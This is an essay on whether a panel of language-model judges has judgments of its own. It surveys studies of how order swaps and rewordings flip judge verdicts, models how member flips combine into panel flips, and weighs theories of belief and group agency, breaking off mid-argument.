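# Framing invariance and whether a panel of AI models has judgments of its own

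## What is a panel of models, and what would it be for it to judge?

Developers who need to compare thousands of pairs of AI-written answers often use language models to judge which answer in each pair is better. To guard against the quirks of any single model, they may ask several and combine the votes. Suppose three models compare two answers, X and Y, to a user's question. With X first in the prompt, two of the three vote for X. The operator then swaps the order of the answers, changing nothing else, and two of the three vote for Y.

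| | X comes first | Y comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | X | X |
| Model 2 | X | Y |
| Model 3 | Y | Y |
| Majority | X | Y |

Only Model 2 changed its vote, and both times it picked whichever answer came first. Since the other two disagree, its vote settles the outcome. A developer who ran the comparison once would have recorded a win and noticed nothing wrong. One who ran it both ways has to interpret two conflicting results. The three models may favour X as a group, and the second listing skewed the vote. They may regard the two answers as about equal. Or they may have no view as a group, and the majority is just what the procedure happened to return.

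### From prompt to verdict

A *panel* is a group of two or more language models that assess the same item. The answers, texts or options it compares are the *candidates*. A fixed function, the *aggregation rule*, turns the members' votes into a single output, and the output on one occasion is the panel's *verdict*.

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) built an influential early panel from three fairly small models made by different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They wanted to save money and to dilute a single judge's tendency to favour its own output. Each model scored the item separately, and a voting function pooled the scores. When the only options were "correct" and "incorrect", the panel took the most common label. For comparisons of chat responses, the models gave scores from 1 to 5 and the panel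 took the average, because three models often produced no clear majority.

The rule for combining a panel's votes can matter as much as the votes. Suppose three members compare two options on a scale where 3 means "no difference", and their scores are 4, 4 and 1. Two of the three favor the same option, so it wins under majority rule, but the average is exactly 3, or no difference.

*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, writes out the majority rule for three members who assess whether a solution is correct (C) or incorrect (I):

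$$V(v_1,v_2,v_3)=\begin{cases}C & \text{if at least two votes are } C\\ I & \text{if at least two votes are } I\\ \text{undefined} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The same study describes a panel that deliberates. Each model first gives its own verdict, with reasons, independently. In the next round it reads its previous verdict and those of its peers, criticises them and revises its own. The debate stops when all three agree. If they still disagree after five rounds, the majority rule above applies.

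In a more public example, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok sat as jurors in a mock robbery trial at the University of North Carolina (UNC) in October 2025. UNC's *AI jury finds teen not guilty* (2025) reports that ChatGPT at first leaned towards conviction, Claude argued for acquittal and Grok was "torn". After several rounds of discussion, all three acquitted. The judge in the real case on which the trial was based had convicted.

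It is not clear how much discussion contributes. The panels in *Reasoning Jury* (2026) looked for faulty steps in written chains of reasoning. Majority voting found only 38–63% of the faults, because members seldom picked exactly the same step. But simply listing every fault that any member named captured most of the benefit of having several judges, and deliberation was more accurate than that list in only four of six panels.

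Discussion changes what kind of thing the panel is. Only the rule that counts their votes connects the members of a voting panel. In a deliberating panel, each member's later votes depend on what the others wrote, so one model's susceptibility to order effects can spread to its peers, or the peers can correct it. A deliberating panel also has a shared record of reasons, which separate votes lack.

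### Presentations and flips

A *presentation* is a particular order, wording or response format used to ask a question. *Framing invariance* means giving the same answer across all presentations with the same question and the same relevant information.

The idea comes from the theory of rational choice. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman hold that a rational person's preferences should not depend on how the options are described. They call this principle invariance; the economist Kenneth Arrow had called it extensionality. To show people violating it, they cite a study that gave people statistics on surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read how many patients out of 100 survive, and others read how many die. The figures were equivalent, but 18% of those given survival figures preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those given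 mortality figures.

Tversky and Kahneman's principle concerns a decision maker's preferences. Under it, two descriptions pose the same problem if the decision maker would, on reflection, see them that way. With a panel, it is not obvious who is supposed to do the reflecting. This hardly matters for the order of X and Y, since nobody thinks the order of two answers affects their quality. It matters more for rewordings, where a small change may alter the question's meaning.

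A *member flip* is a change in one model's vote between two equivalent presentations, and a *panel flip* is a change in the combined verdict. When a panel takes a simple majority vote on a single question, a panel flip requires at least one member flip, because the verdict depends only on the votes. But member flips can occur without a panel flip. If Model 1 had moved from X to Y and Model 3 from Y to X, with Model 2 staying at X, the majority would have been X both times. The rate of member flips therefore doesn't determine the rate of panel flips. For single models, the flip rate ranges from 11.7% of pairs for a MiniMax model in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) to 78.8% for the Gemma judges that Awuni, Achenie and colleagues tested in *Who Judges Matters* (2026).

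Flips also differ from run-to-run noise. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts on different runs. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) switched this randomness off and gave four models the same 100 pairs twice in the same order. No verdict changed. When they swapped the order, between 19 and 47 of the 100 verdicts changed, depending on the model.

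The term "flip rate" does not always mean this. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines it as the share of repeated trials that depart from the judge's own majority answer. The paper distinguishes random variation within one judge from its preference for a position, its sensitivity to wording and settings, and its disagreement with other judges. But the main experiment shuffled the order between trials, so the flip rate combines random variation with the effect of order.

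ChatGPT changed its position in the mock trial after reading new arguments. A juror who holds real opinions should be open to new arguments, so this change was not a flip in either sense.

### Verdicts and judgments

A *judgment* is an attitude of accepting or rejecting a proposition, for instance that X is the better answer, and it persists when nobody is asking about it. It is close to what philosophers mean by belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes as, roughly, the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case. A verdict is an event that may or may not express a judgment.

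Many procedures return verdicts without making judgments. A coin toss decides which team kicks off, but the coin has no preference between the teams. A thermometer's reading depends on the temperature, but the thermometer has no beliefs about it. Some living things are like the thermometer in this respect. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them towards deeper, oxygen-poor water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Fred Dretske held that these magnets represent a direction but that the bacteria lack full-fledged beliefs. He thought belief required many such systems working together, acquired partly through learning and ready to guide behaviour.

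A panel adds a further complication, because its verdict combines several outputs. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, List calls a majority opinion an aggregate attitude, meaning a summary of what individuals think, relative to some aggregation rule. One can ascribe such an attitude even to a generation of teenagers who have never met. Doing so does not imply a group agent over and above the individuals, and List thinks it would be a mistake to look for a fact about the aggregate attitude that is independent of the rule. To ascribe what he calls a corporate attitude, by contrast, is to treat the group as an agent in its own right. On this classification, the verdict of a panel that merely votes is at most an aggregate attitude, unless someone gives a reason to count it as more.

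A verdict can differ from a judgment even in ordinary evaluation practice. Awuni and colleagues showed every judge every pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie if the judge named a different winner each time. This is a sensible precaution against a preference for the first answer, and it makes the recorded result independent of the order. But the judge may never have rated the two answers as equally good. The tie comes from the scoring rule, which, as they note, also discards any genuine preference the judge had on those pairs.

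An unstable verdict is not necessarily wrong, and its instability does not by itself show that the panel made no judgment. A verdict is correct if it picks the better answer by the relevant standard, while the reliability of the procedure depends on how it performs over many items. Whether the verdict expresses a judgment depends on what the panel is like. A good record does not settle that question, just as a thermometer's accuracy does not show that it judges the temperature.

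A model's verdict can be stable without being correct. Shaik and colleagues compared their four models' verdicts with the reference answers in JudgeBench, a benchmark of paired responses. Where a model's vote survived the swap, its original verdict matched the reference 60–69% of the time, so 31–40% of the stable verdicts were wrong. Where the vote flipped, the original verdict still matched the reference 47–51% of the time. A rate near 50% is roughly expected there, because the two verdicts on a flipped pair name opposite winners and one of them must match the reference.

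Like stability, agreement among members doesn't guarantee that a verdict is correct. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. The models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and on 29 of those they were all wrong. At least five members would have to change their votes to overturn any of those 29 verdicts, so a panel's verdict can be both wrong and very stable.

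### What interpretivism adds

Whether language models believe anything is in dispute. After the mock trial, Matthew Kotzen, who chairs UNC's philosophy department, called it "dramatically unsettled" whether predicting the next word amounts to anything like belief, UNC School of Law reported. *Interpretivism* offers a way to make progress without first settling what goes on inside a model. On this view, a system has the beliefs that best predict and make sense of its behaviour, assuming it is broadly rational. In Daniel Dennett's version, the best known, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what such an agent in its position would believe and want, and see whether it acts accordingly. If this strategy works reliably, the system has those beliefs, whatever it is made of. Representationalists disagree, because they think believing something requires an internal representation of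 it that plays the right role in the system's thinking, for example by being available for inference and planning.

On interpretivism, flips matter directly, because the pattern of actual and possible behaviour is the only basis for attributing judgments. An interpreter who credits the three-model panel with the judgment that X is better will predict the wrong verdict whenever Y comes first. But this does not necessarily mean the panel has no judgment. Another interpreter might credit it with judging that the answers are close, and explain the rest as a bias towards whichever comes first. Both interpretations may fit the evidence tolerably well. Interpretivists have long tolerated this kind of indeterminacy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* takes its lesson to be that there is no unique, correct way to determine what someone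 means and believes. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, goes further and argues that interpretivists should embrace such indeterminacy, since people ascribe beliefs by many different standards.

### The argument from flips

The case against the panel's having a judgment is short:

1. If a system has a judgment on a question, its verdict on that question stays the same across equivalent presentations.
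2. This panel's verdict on whether X is better than Y changes between equivalent presentations.
3. So this panel has no judgment on whether X is better than Y.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion applies only to X and Y. A panel that flips on that pair may be steady on another pair where one answer is plainly bad. Premise 1 also gives only a necessary condition for judging, so never flipping would not show that a panel judges anything.

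Premise 2 depends partly on how often combined verdicts, as opposed to single votes, change with order or wording, which can be measured. It also matters where the changes come from. If a panel's verdict can depend on framing even when every member is consistent, using better members will not solve the problem.

Premise 1, the philosophical claim, is strong as it stands. Read strictly, it implies that a system has no judgment of its own if even one odd wording changes its verdict. Theories of group agency might offer some support. List and Philip Pettit's, for example, requires a group to form consistent and complete attitudes whatever rational attitudes its members hold. But that requirement may not cover framing, and rival accounts of group belief may not impose it. If people's answers shift with framing but they still have determinate beliefs, premise 1 is false as a claim about systems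 in general, and its defenders must explain why panels should meet a higher standard. Single models raise the same difficulty, since it may be possible to ascribe beliefs to a model even when its answers change with framing.

Both premises depend on the word "equivalent". A defender of the panel can always reply that the second presentation was a slightly different question. Whether that reply succeeds depends on which changes in presentation should not affect a judgment.

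One can also accept both premises and still say that the panel judges something. The prompt in the opening case forced a choice between X and Y. Other protocols, including one that *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) examines, let the judge answer "equal". If all three models would answer "equal" whichever candidate came first, the panel's flips under forced choice would be poor evidence that it has no view of how X and Y compare.

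## How often do panel verdicts change with order or wording?

Researchers have often measured how often single judges change their verdicts when the order changes, but they have rarely measured this for a panel's combined verdict. To infer the effect on a panel from single judges' flip rates, we need to know how many verdicts would change if the same question were repeated unchanged, and whether the panel's members flip on the same items.

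### Order flips in single judges

Awuni and colleagues tested four judges, one from each of four families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The judges compared answers written by models from the same four families. Each judge saw six pairings of answers to each of 194 prompts, in both orders, which made 9,312 judgments across the four judges. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of the pairs. Gemma's rate of 78.8% raised the average, but Yi (53.4%), Llama (47.3%) and Qwen (42.1%) also flipped often.

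Flip rates were much lower in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, which tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax on LLMBar, an adversarial set of 419 pairs. The smallest Qwen3 flipped on 32.0% of the pairs, and the MiniMax models on 11.7–14.7%. Across the eight judges, the more accurate ones flipped less (r = −0.957). Some of this correlation is inevitable, because each pair has one right answer and a judge that always picks it never flips.

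*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* tested judges on summaries, which have no such right answer. Four models summarised 200 Guardian science articles, with each summary kept to about a tenth of its article's length. Four judges then each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, the flip rate ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

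In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) report the lowest figures. They gave the same prompts to two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Beyond the changes that came from repeating the prompt, swapping the order of the answers changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts for the two older judges, and at most 6 for each of the 2026 judges.

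Order also matters when models decide disputes. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models judged legal arguments that GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 had written for the two parties. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed who won in 11–58% of trials, depending on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no statistically significant preference for the party presented first or second, yet the reversal changed its verdict in 18% of trials. A judge can therefore show no order bias on average even when order changes many of its individual verdicts.

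### Why the rates differ

Model generation explains part of the spread. The best evidence comes from Lukassen and colleagues, who gave old and new judges identical prompts. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, and which are mostly language models fine-tuned for the purpose. All eight were new in 2026, yet all had a position bias, with an effect of up to 24 in 100 verdicts. Two of them were built on Qwen3.8-27B, one of the 2026 judges that hardly reacted to order. Converting a language model into a decision model seems to bring the bias back, though the experiment could not isolate what about the conversion causes this. Decision models cost far less than ordinary judges, which makes them tempting for a large panel.

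Verdicts flip more often in close contests, and the judge's own confidence is a better guide to closeness than the similarity of the texts. The summary study found that the pairs on which a judge flipped were hardly more alike in wording or structure than those on which it was stable, though all the pairs were near-paraphrases, which may have left little variation to detect. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, irrelevant cues flipped 30% of a typed decision model's verdicts when it had given its original answer a probability below 0.6, and 3% when that probability was above 0.9.

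Forced choice also affects verdicts, because a judge that sees no difference must still name a winner. Yagubyan chose strong, closely matched answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately. When the same judges compared the answers directly, they still often picked a winner.

Letting the judge answer "Equal" should then turn flips into ties. In the summary study this happened only in part. With the article placed before the summaries, GPT-5-mini's results were as follows:

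| Outcome across the two orders | Forced choice | "Equal" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Same summary wins both times | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| Winner reverses | 27.1% | 12.8% |
| "Equal" in one order only (one-sided tie) | – | 26.4% |
| "Equal" in both orders (stable tie) | – | 12.6% |

When judges could answer "Equal", outright reversals fell by half, but one-sided ties, where a judge answers "Equal" in only one of the two orders, more than offset the drop. Total disagreement between orders rose in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. DeepSeek-V3.1 used "Equal" only once in 1,200 pairs, yet its reversals under this layout rose from 53.2% to 69.8% when the option was available.

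We would expect a judge that regards two candidates as equally good to give a stable tie. In all eight combinations, stable ties when the judge could answer "Equal" were less than half as common as reversals under forced choice. More than half of the reversed pairs therefore did not become stable ties, so the judge seeing no difference between the candidates can explain only a minority of the reversals.

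The results changed when the judges first wrote an assessment of each summary and then compared the two on four separate criteria. With "Equal" allowed, stable ties made up 51–67% of these comparisons, and the same summary won in both orders in only 9–29%. Total order disagreement was lower than under any other combination of the two measures, but much of this gain in stability came from judges declining to pick a winner. How often a judge expresses indifference evidently depends on how it is asked for a verdict, which makes it harder to infer from a flip what the judge thinks.

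### How much is noise?

Some verdicts would change between two calls even if order had no influence. Suppose a judge picks answer X with probability $p$ on every call, wherever X stands in the prompt. Two calls disagree if the first picks X and the second Y, or the other way round:

$$R_{\text{noise}} = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p) \leq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Chance alone can make a judge's verdict flip up to half the time, with the maximum when it is equally likely to pick either answer. If a judge picks X 82% of the time regardless of order, two of its verdicts will disagree about 30% of the time, whether or not the answers are swapped between them. A 30% flip rate on its own is therefore not evidence of framing.

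Awuni and colleagues point out that noise of this kind cannot explain a rate above 50%, even if $p$ varies from item to item, but position bias can. If a judge ignores the content and picks the first slot with probability $q$, the two calls name different answers whenever it picks the same slot twice, which happens with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Under this assumption, Gemma's 78.8% corresponds to choosing the first answer about 88% of the time, and Yi's 53.4% to about 63%. Llama and Qwen fall below 50%, so their flip rates alone are not enough to distinguish noise from a milder position bias.

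A flip rate below 50% can still be entirely due to order. Five of the eight typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested never changed a verdict when the identical prompt was repeated, yet all five had a position bias, so noise cannot explain their flips. The better test is to measure what the researchers call the *excess*, which is the share of verdicts that change under the altered prompt minus the share that change on a plain repetition.

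Subtracting can reorder the judges. The summary study repeated its prompts on 50 of the articles, which permits this comparison for forced choices with the summaries placed first:

| Judge | Changed on repeating | Changed on swapping | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45.9% | 44.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 48.6% | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 32.7% | 28.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 23.7% | 8.8 |

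GPT-5-mini has the highest raw flip rate, but GPT-4o-mini is more sensitive to order. Repetition alone would produce over half of GPT-OSS-120b's flip rate. The differences are approximate, partly because the swaps covered all 200 articles and partly because a random change can undo one that the order caused.

The same correction narrows the gap between the low figures above. The 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' experiment changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts on a repeat, so an excess of at most 6 points could mean a raw flip rate of up to about 15%. That is close to the MiniMax models' uncorrected rate on LLMBar.

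### Rewording the question

Fewer studies test wording than order, partly because it is harder to guarantee that rewording a question preserves its meaning. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) were unusually careful about this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*. Their judges read a safety policy and a record of what an AI agent had done, then ruled the behaviour safe or unsafe. The researchers rewrote the policy by changing its syntax, substituting synonyms or moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators checked that each rewrite preserved the policy's force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default rule and threshold.

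These rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rate for identical repeats. For comparison, Weng and colleagues also loosened the policy, such as by replacing "must not" with "should avoid". This changed 32–71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe, so the judges were at least responding to the policy's content. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, changed its verdicts no more often under the equivalent rewrites than under identical repeats. These wording effects seem smaller than the order effects in many older judges.

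Verdicts change more when the candidate answers themselves are edited. Lukassen and colleagues rewrote answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, attached invented citations, or padded them with extra text. The 2026 judges, which had nearly stopped reacting to order, still reacted to tone and turned against the better answer when it carried a fake citation. All five also penalised the better answer when it was padded. These results are weaker evidence about framing than order swaps are, because an angry rewrite may also be less clear, and a judge may have good reason to mark down an invented source.

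### From member flips to panel flips

Suppose all $n$ members of a panel, with $n$ odd, vote for X. The operator swaps the order, and each member independently flips with probability $r$. The majority changes if more than half of them flip:

$$P(\text{panel flip}) = \sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j} r^{j}(1-r)^{n-j}$$

For three members with $r = 0.3$, the probability that exactly two flip is $3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 = 0.189$, and the probability that all three flip is $0.3^3 = 0.027$. The panel's verdict therefore flips 21.6% of the time. The last column below gives the flip rate, calculated the same way, for panels that began with the narrowest possible majority, 2–1 or 5–4.

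| Each member's flip rate | Members | Panel flips after a unanimous vote | Panel flips after a one-vote majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 21.6% | 38.4% |
| 30% | 9 | 9.9% | 43.9% |
| 55% | 3 | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| 55% | 9 | 62.1% | 51.4% |

When a verdict is unanimous and each member flips less than half the time, voting makes the panel flip less often than its members do, and a panel of nine flips less often than a panel of three. When members flip more than half the time, the panel flips more often than they do. At 55%, roughly the average that Awuni and colleagues found, nine independent judges would overturn their own unanimous verdict 62% of the time. If the original majority was narrow, the panel flips more often than its members even when they flip only 30% of the time.

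If all the members flip together, a panel of any size flips as often as one judge, whether that judge's rate is 30% or 55%.

Members can flip together without influencing one another because some items are more sensitive to order or wording than others. For example, each judge might flip 5% of the time on half of the items and 55% of the time on the other half, independently of the other judges on any given item. The average is still 30%, but a nine-member panel that starts out unanimous would almost never flip on the first half and would flip 62% of the time on the second, or 31% overall. An operator who knew only the average and assumed independence would predict 9.9%.

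### Do real panels flip together?

The best evidence on panels concerns shared errors rather than shared flips. Kohli recorded where each of nine judges departed from the majority of human annotators, and found a mean correlation of $\bar\phi = 0.391$ between one judge's errors and another's. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

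If their errors had been independent, the nine judges should have reached about 94% accuracy as a panel. They reached 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Drawing members from different companies hardly helped, since the three most correlated pairs were each made up of models from different companies. Having the models reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

If flips were correlated as strongly as these errors, nine judges that each flip 30% of the time would overturn a unanimous verdict about 26% of the time, and three judges about 28%. These figures come from a beta-binomial model, in which the flip probability varies across items enough to produce this correlation. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* used the same kind of model to predict the accuracy of juries made by sampling one AI model repeatedly, and was accurate to within two percentage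 points. Applying it to flips is an extrapolation, but it suggests that real panels are much closer to flipping together than to flipping independently.

Two other results support this. Lukassen and colleagues estimated how likely each prompt was to flip a verdict, first for typed decision models and then for the 2026 language-model judges, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.95. When prompts were rewritten in an emotional tone, the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in the language models' flips, so some rewrites flipped almost every judge and others almost none. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a jury of three language models gave the same wrong answer as a decision model on 82 of the 83 items where that model had been confidently wrong.

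The effect of order also depends on which slot each panel member favours. If two judges favour opposite slots, swapping the answers exchanges their votes and leaves the count unchanged, but if they favour the same slot, both votes move to the same answer and can change the majority.

The evidence is mixed on whether judges in a panel share a position bias. In *BayesJudge* (2026), three judges of the same summaries all favoured the second slot, though Claude Haiku 4.5 did so far more strongly than DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One reason may be that a single prompt layout can bias a whole panel in the same direction. In the summary study, judges usually favoured the slot next to the article, and when the summaries came before the article, all four judges favoured the second. In other studies the bias varied by model. *DIAL* (2026) found position effects of opposite sign within a five-judge panel. In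 *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), where judges chose a score from a list, GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option and Gemma-3-27B the last. A panel designer might pair such judges deliberately, but their biases would cancel only if they were about equally strong.

Majority voting can strengthen a tendency that members share. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave judges claims with conflicting evidence and counted how often they still declared the claim supported or refuted. On one dataset, a single judge did so 84.0% of the time and a three-judge majority did so 88.7% of the time. A second dataset showed no such increase.

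### Measurements of the combined verdict

Few studies report how often a combined verdict flips. Awuni and colleagues' 55.4% pools the reversals of individual judges. Since all four judges saw every pair in both orders, someone could calculate the panel's own rate from their records, given a rule for 2–2 ties. Kohli reran the nine-judge panel with a reworded prompt and again with the labels in reverse order. Its accuracy changed only slightly, from 72.0% to 72.5% with the reworded prompt and 72.9% with the reversed labels. Many verdicts could still have flipped, because those that became right could offset those that became wrong.

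Other studies aggregate the votes of one model. Yagubyan put ten questions to two judges 20 times each under two equivalent prompt templates, and the majority answer changed in 25% of cases. The sample is small, but taking a majority of 20 removes much of the run-to-run noise. On average, 11 calls were enough to recover the majority of 50 with 95% probability. *Judged in Company* (2026) tests whether majority verdicts on items, taken over as many as nine orderings, still differ when the items are batched with different other items. Both designs show whether voting can make one judge more consistent, but not what happens when different models vote.

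The most direct evidence that wording can reverse a group's answer comes from models that talk to each other. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, ran groups of 32 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Each copy began on one side of a factual claim about climate, read messages from some of the others and reconsidered, for eight rounds. Fukushima first measured how a single copy responds. If it reads $k$ messages, $l$ of them for the correct side, the probability that it then takes the correct side is roughly

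$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(h + \beta_T\, l + \beta_F\,(k-l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The weight $\beta_T$ is positive and $\beta_F$ negative, and both shrink as the copy reads more messages. The term $h$ is the pull of the claim's own wording before the copy has read anything.

Fukushima predicted from these measurements that the copies could not reach a wrong consensus if each read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the other 31. The prediction failed. Even when 24 of the 32 copies started on the correct side, that side won only 28–45% of the time. The message weights were accurate, but $h$ varied from claim to claim, and the claims in the group experiment favoured the correct side less than the earlier ones did.

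Fukushima then rewrote four false claims to deny what they had asserted, which made "true" the correct answer. Three of the rewrites were strict negations. The groups tended to affirm the original claims, so only 0–43% of copies ended on the correct side. They also affirmed the rewrites, so 98–100% of copies were correct. In effect, the same group endorsed a claim and its denial. A bias towards whatever the claim asserts would produce this pattern, but a fixed preference for truth or for falsehood would not.

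That bias did not appear in every model. Groups of Qwen3 8B rejected one true claim whenever fewer than 62.5% of copies accepted it at the start. Llama 3.3 70B showed no detectable bias towards assertions when tested one copy at a time, and Fukushima did not test it in groups. A single copy of the smaller Llama showed the bias with no messages to read, so discussion did not cause it, and it persisted through eight rounds of discussion.

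## Does group agency require robust rationality, and does that cover framing?

A panel's flips count against its having a judgment only if judging requires a verdict to survive changes of presentation. Christian List and Philip Pettit's theory of group agency, developed most fully in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, might supply such a requirement. They hold that some groups have beliefs and goals of their own. In *Group agency and social ontology*, a summary of the project, List explains that good social science often has to ascribe such states to groups as well as to individuals. He adds that group agency still has "individualistic" foundations, since what a group believes or does depends on its members and on how they are organised.

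### What makes a group an agent

List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defines an agent as an entity that meets three conditions. It has representational states, which encode how it takes things to be, and motivational states, which encode how it would like them to be. It can also act on its environment to pursue its goals, in line with its representations. List thinks agency can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware", and he describes group agents as AI systems whose hardware is social. If a panel of language models were an agent, its hardware would be both social and electronic.

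Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, illustrates the conditions with a robot that sets things upright on a table. Its receptors scan the glasses, cups and bottles. When a bottle is on its side, the robot adjusts its movements to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction. A sunflower also has a goal of sorts, since it keeps turning towards the sun, but Pettit does not count it as an agent because an agent must keep pursuing its goal under more significant changes than a change in the sun's angle.

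Many groups fail this test. Suppose some people on a beach see a child in danger in the water and form a human chain to reach the child. They act together, but Pettit denies that they make up a group agent. Nothing about how the group is organised gives us reason to think there is a determinate fact about what it would have done if its members had been hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff edge. A corporation, by contrast, has procedures for deciding what to do in new situations, so Pettit thinks there is a fact about how its attitudes would change if circumstances changed. He allows that this fact is "indeterminate in certain ways" and covers only the situations the corporation is organised to cope with.

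A panel of models does better than the beach group in that its procedure returns a verdict on any new pair of answers. Random variation aside, there is therefore a fact about what that verdict would be. But if the verdict changes with the order of the answers, there is no such fact until someone fixes the order.

List argues that we cannot explain the behaviour of some collectives, such as firms and states, without treating them as agents, and that this gives us a provisional reason to think they literally are agents. The argument does not extend to pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, or to workers on strike, who cooperate but remain separate agents. It still applies to a group whose members disagree, provided that we need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does.

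By this standard a simple voting panel is a poor candidate for group agency. Anyone who knows the three votes and the majority rule can predict the verdict exactly, and crediting the panel with an opinion adds nothing to the explanation. Other groups may escape this objection, even though what they do also depends on their members. List points out that the dependence can be holistic, meaning that the group's attitude to one proposition may depend on what the members think about several others, and in extreme cases no member shares that attitude. This defence doesn't apply to a panel that takes a majority vote on a single question, because its verdict depends only on the members' answers to that question.

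### Robust group rationality

An agent that accepted contradictory claims could not use them to guide its actions. List and Pettit therefore require a group agent to be rational, and robustly so. Suppose a group has to decide on an *agenda*, which is a set of propositions and their negations. Each member $i$ has a set of judgments $J_i$ on the agenda, and an aggregation rule $F$ turns the members' sets into one for the group. Robust group rationality combines two conditions:

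- **Universal domain:** $F$ accepts every possible combination $(J_1, \dots, J_n)$ in which each member's own judgments are consistent and complete.
- **Collective rationality:** for each of these combinations, the group's judgments $F(J_1, \dots, J_n)$ are also consistent and complete.

A set of judgments is complete if, for each proposition on the agenda, it includes either the proposition or its negation.

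The first condition excludes groups that are consistent only by luck. When reviewers vote by majority on several connected questions, the results can contradict each other even if each reviewer is consistent, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. Three reviewers who agree about everything avoid this problem, but only because they happen to agree. List and Pettit do not think this is enough for agency. They think a group's consistency should come from how it is organised, so that it lasts when the members' opinions change.

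The political philosopher Gerald Gaus found this requirement too strong and too insensitive to context. In *Constructivist and Ecological Modeling of Group Rationality* (2012), he described List and Pettit's approach as constructivist, partly because it treats the discursive dilemma as a primary challenge to group rationality. He contrasted it with an ecological approach inspired by the economists F. A. Hayek and Vernon Smith and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. An ecological theorist judges a procedure by whether it works well in the environment where people use it. If the members of a committee always have similar opinions, it may not matter that their voting rule would yield a contradiction for some combination of opinions they will never hold.

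In their reply to Gaus, published in the same symposium, List and Pettit accepted that the strength of the condition may vary with the environment. They compared it to a building code, which can reasonably demand more in an earthquake zone than in a region where the ground seldom moves. This is a substantial concession, because it makes an absolute requirement depend on which disturbances a group is likely to face. Even where few disturbances are likely, though, the group's rationality should result from how it is organized and not from luck.

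### Internal and situational robustness

Robust group rationality is a condition on how groups combine their members' attitudes. In 2014 Pettit used the example of a kitchen robot to argue for a more general kind of robustness. On his account, an agent's attitudes must hold up when things vary within the system (*internal robustness*) and keep responding to the evidence when other features of the situation vary (*situational robustness*).

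If the robot that sets bottles upright registered a fallen bottle only when its battery was full, its representation of the bottle would lack internal robustness. If it registered the bottle only on a white tablecloth, the representation would lack situational robustness. A robot with either fault might still set every bottle upright for a week, as long as someone kept the battery full and the cloth white, but we would hesitate to say it was keeping track of the bottles.

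The most obvious internal changes in a group are changes of staff. Pettit says that a group agent must be able to update its attitudes "robustly over changes in or of its personnel". Many panels would have trouble with this, because when two models vote for X and one for Y, replacing one model can reverse the verdict, and nothing else in the panel preserves the old view. A company that replaces a director, by contrast, still has minutes, contracts and policies that preserve its earlier views.

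Pettit does not specify how robust an attitude must be. The threshold cannot be perfection, since every agent we know of goes wrong in some circumstances. This robustness condition therefore does not support the first premise of the argument from flips, which allows no exceptions. At most, it supports a weaker premise, that a system with a judgment gives the same verdict across enough equivalent presentations.

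### Why robust rationality does not entail framing invariance

Universal domain varies what the members think, while framing varies how someone puts the question to them. To see why this matters, let $J_i(f)$ stand for the judgments that member $i$ reports under presentation $f$. The panel's verdict is then

$$V(f) = F\big(J_1(f), \dots, J_n(f)\big)$$

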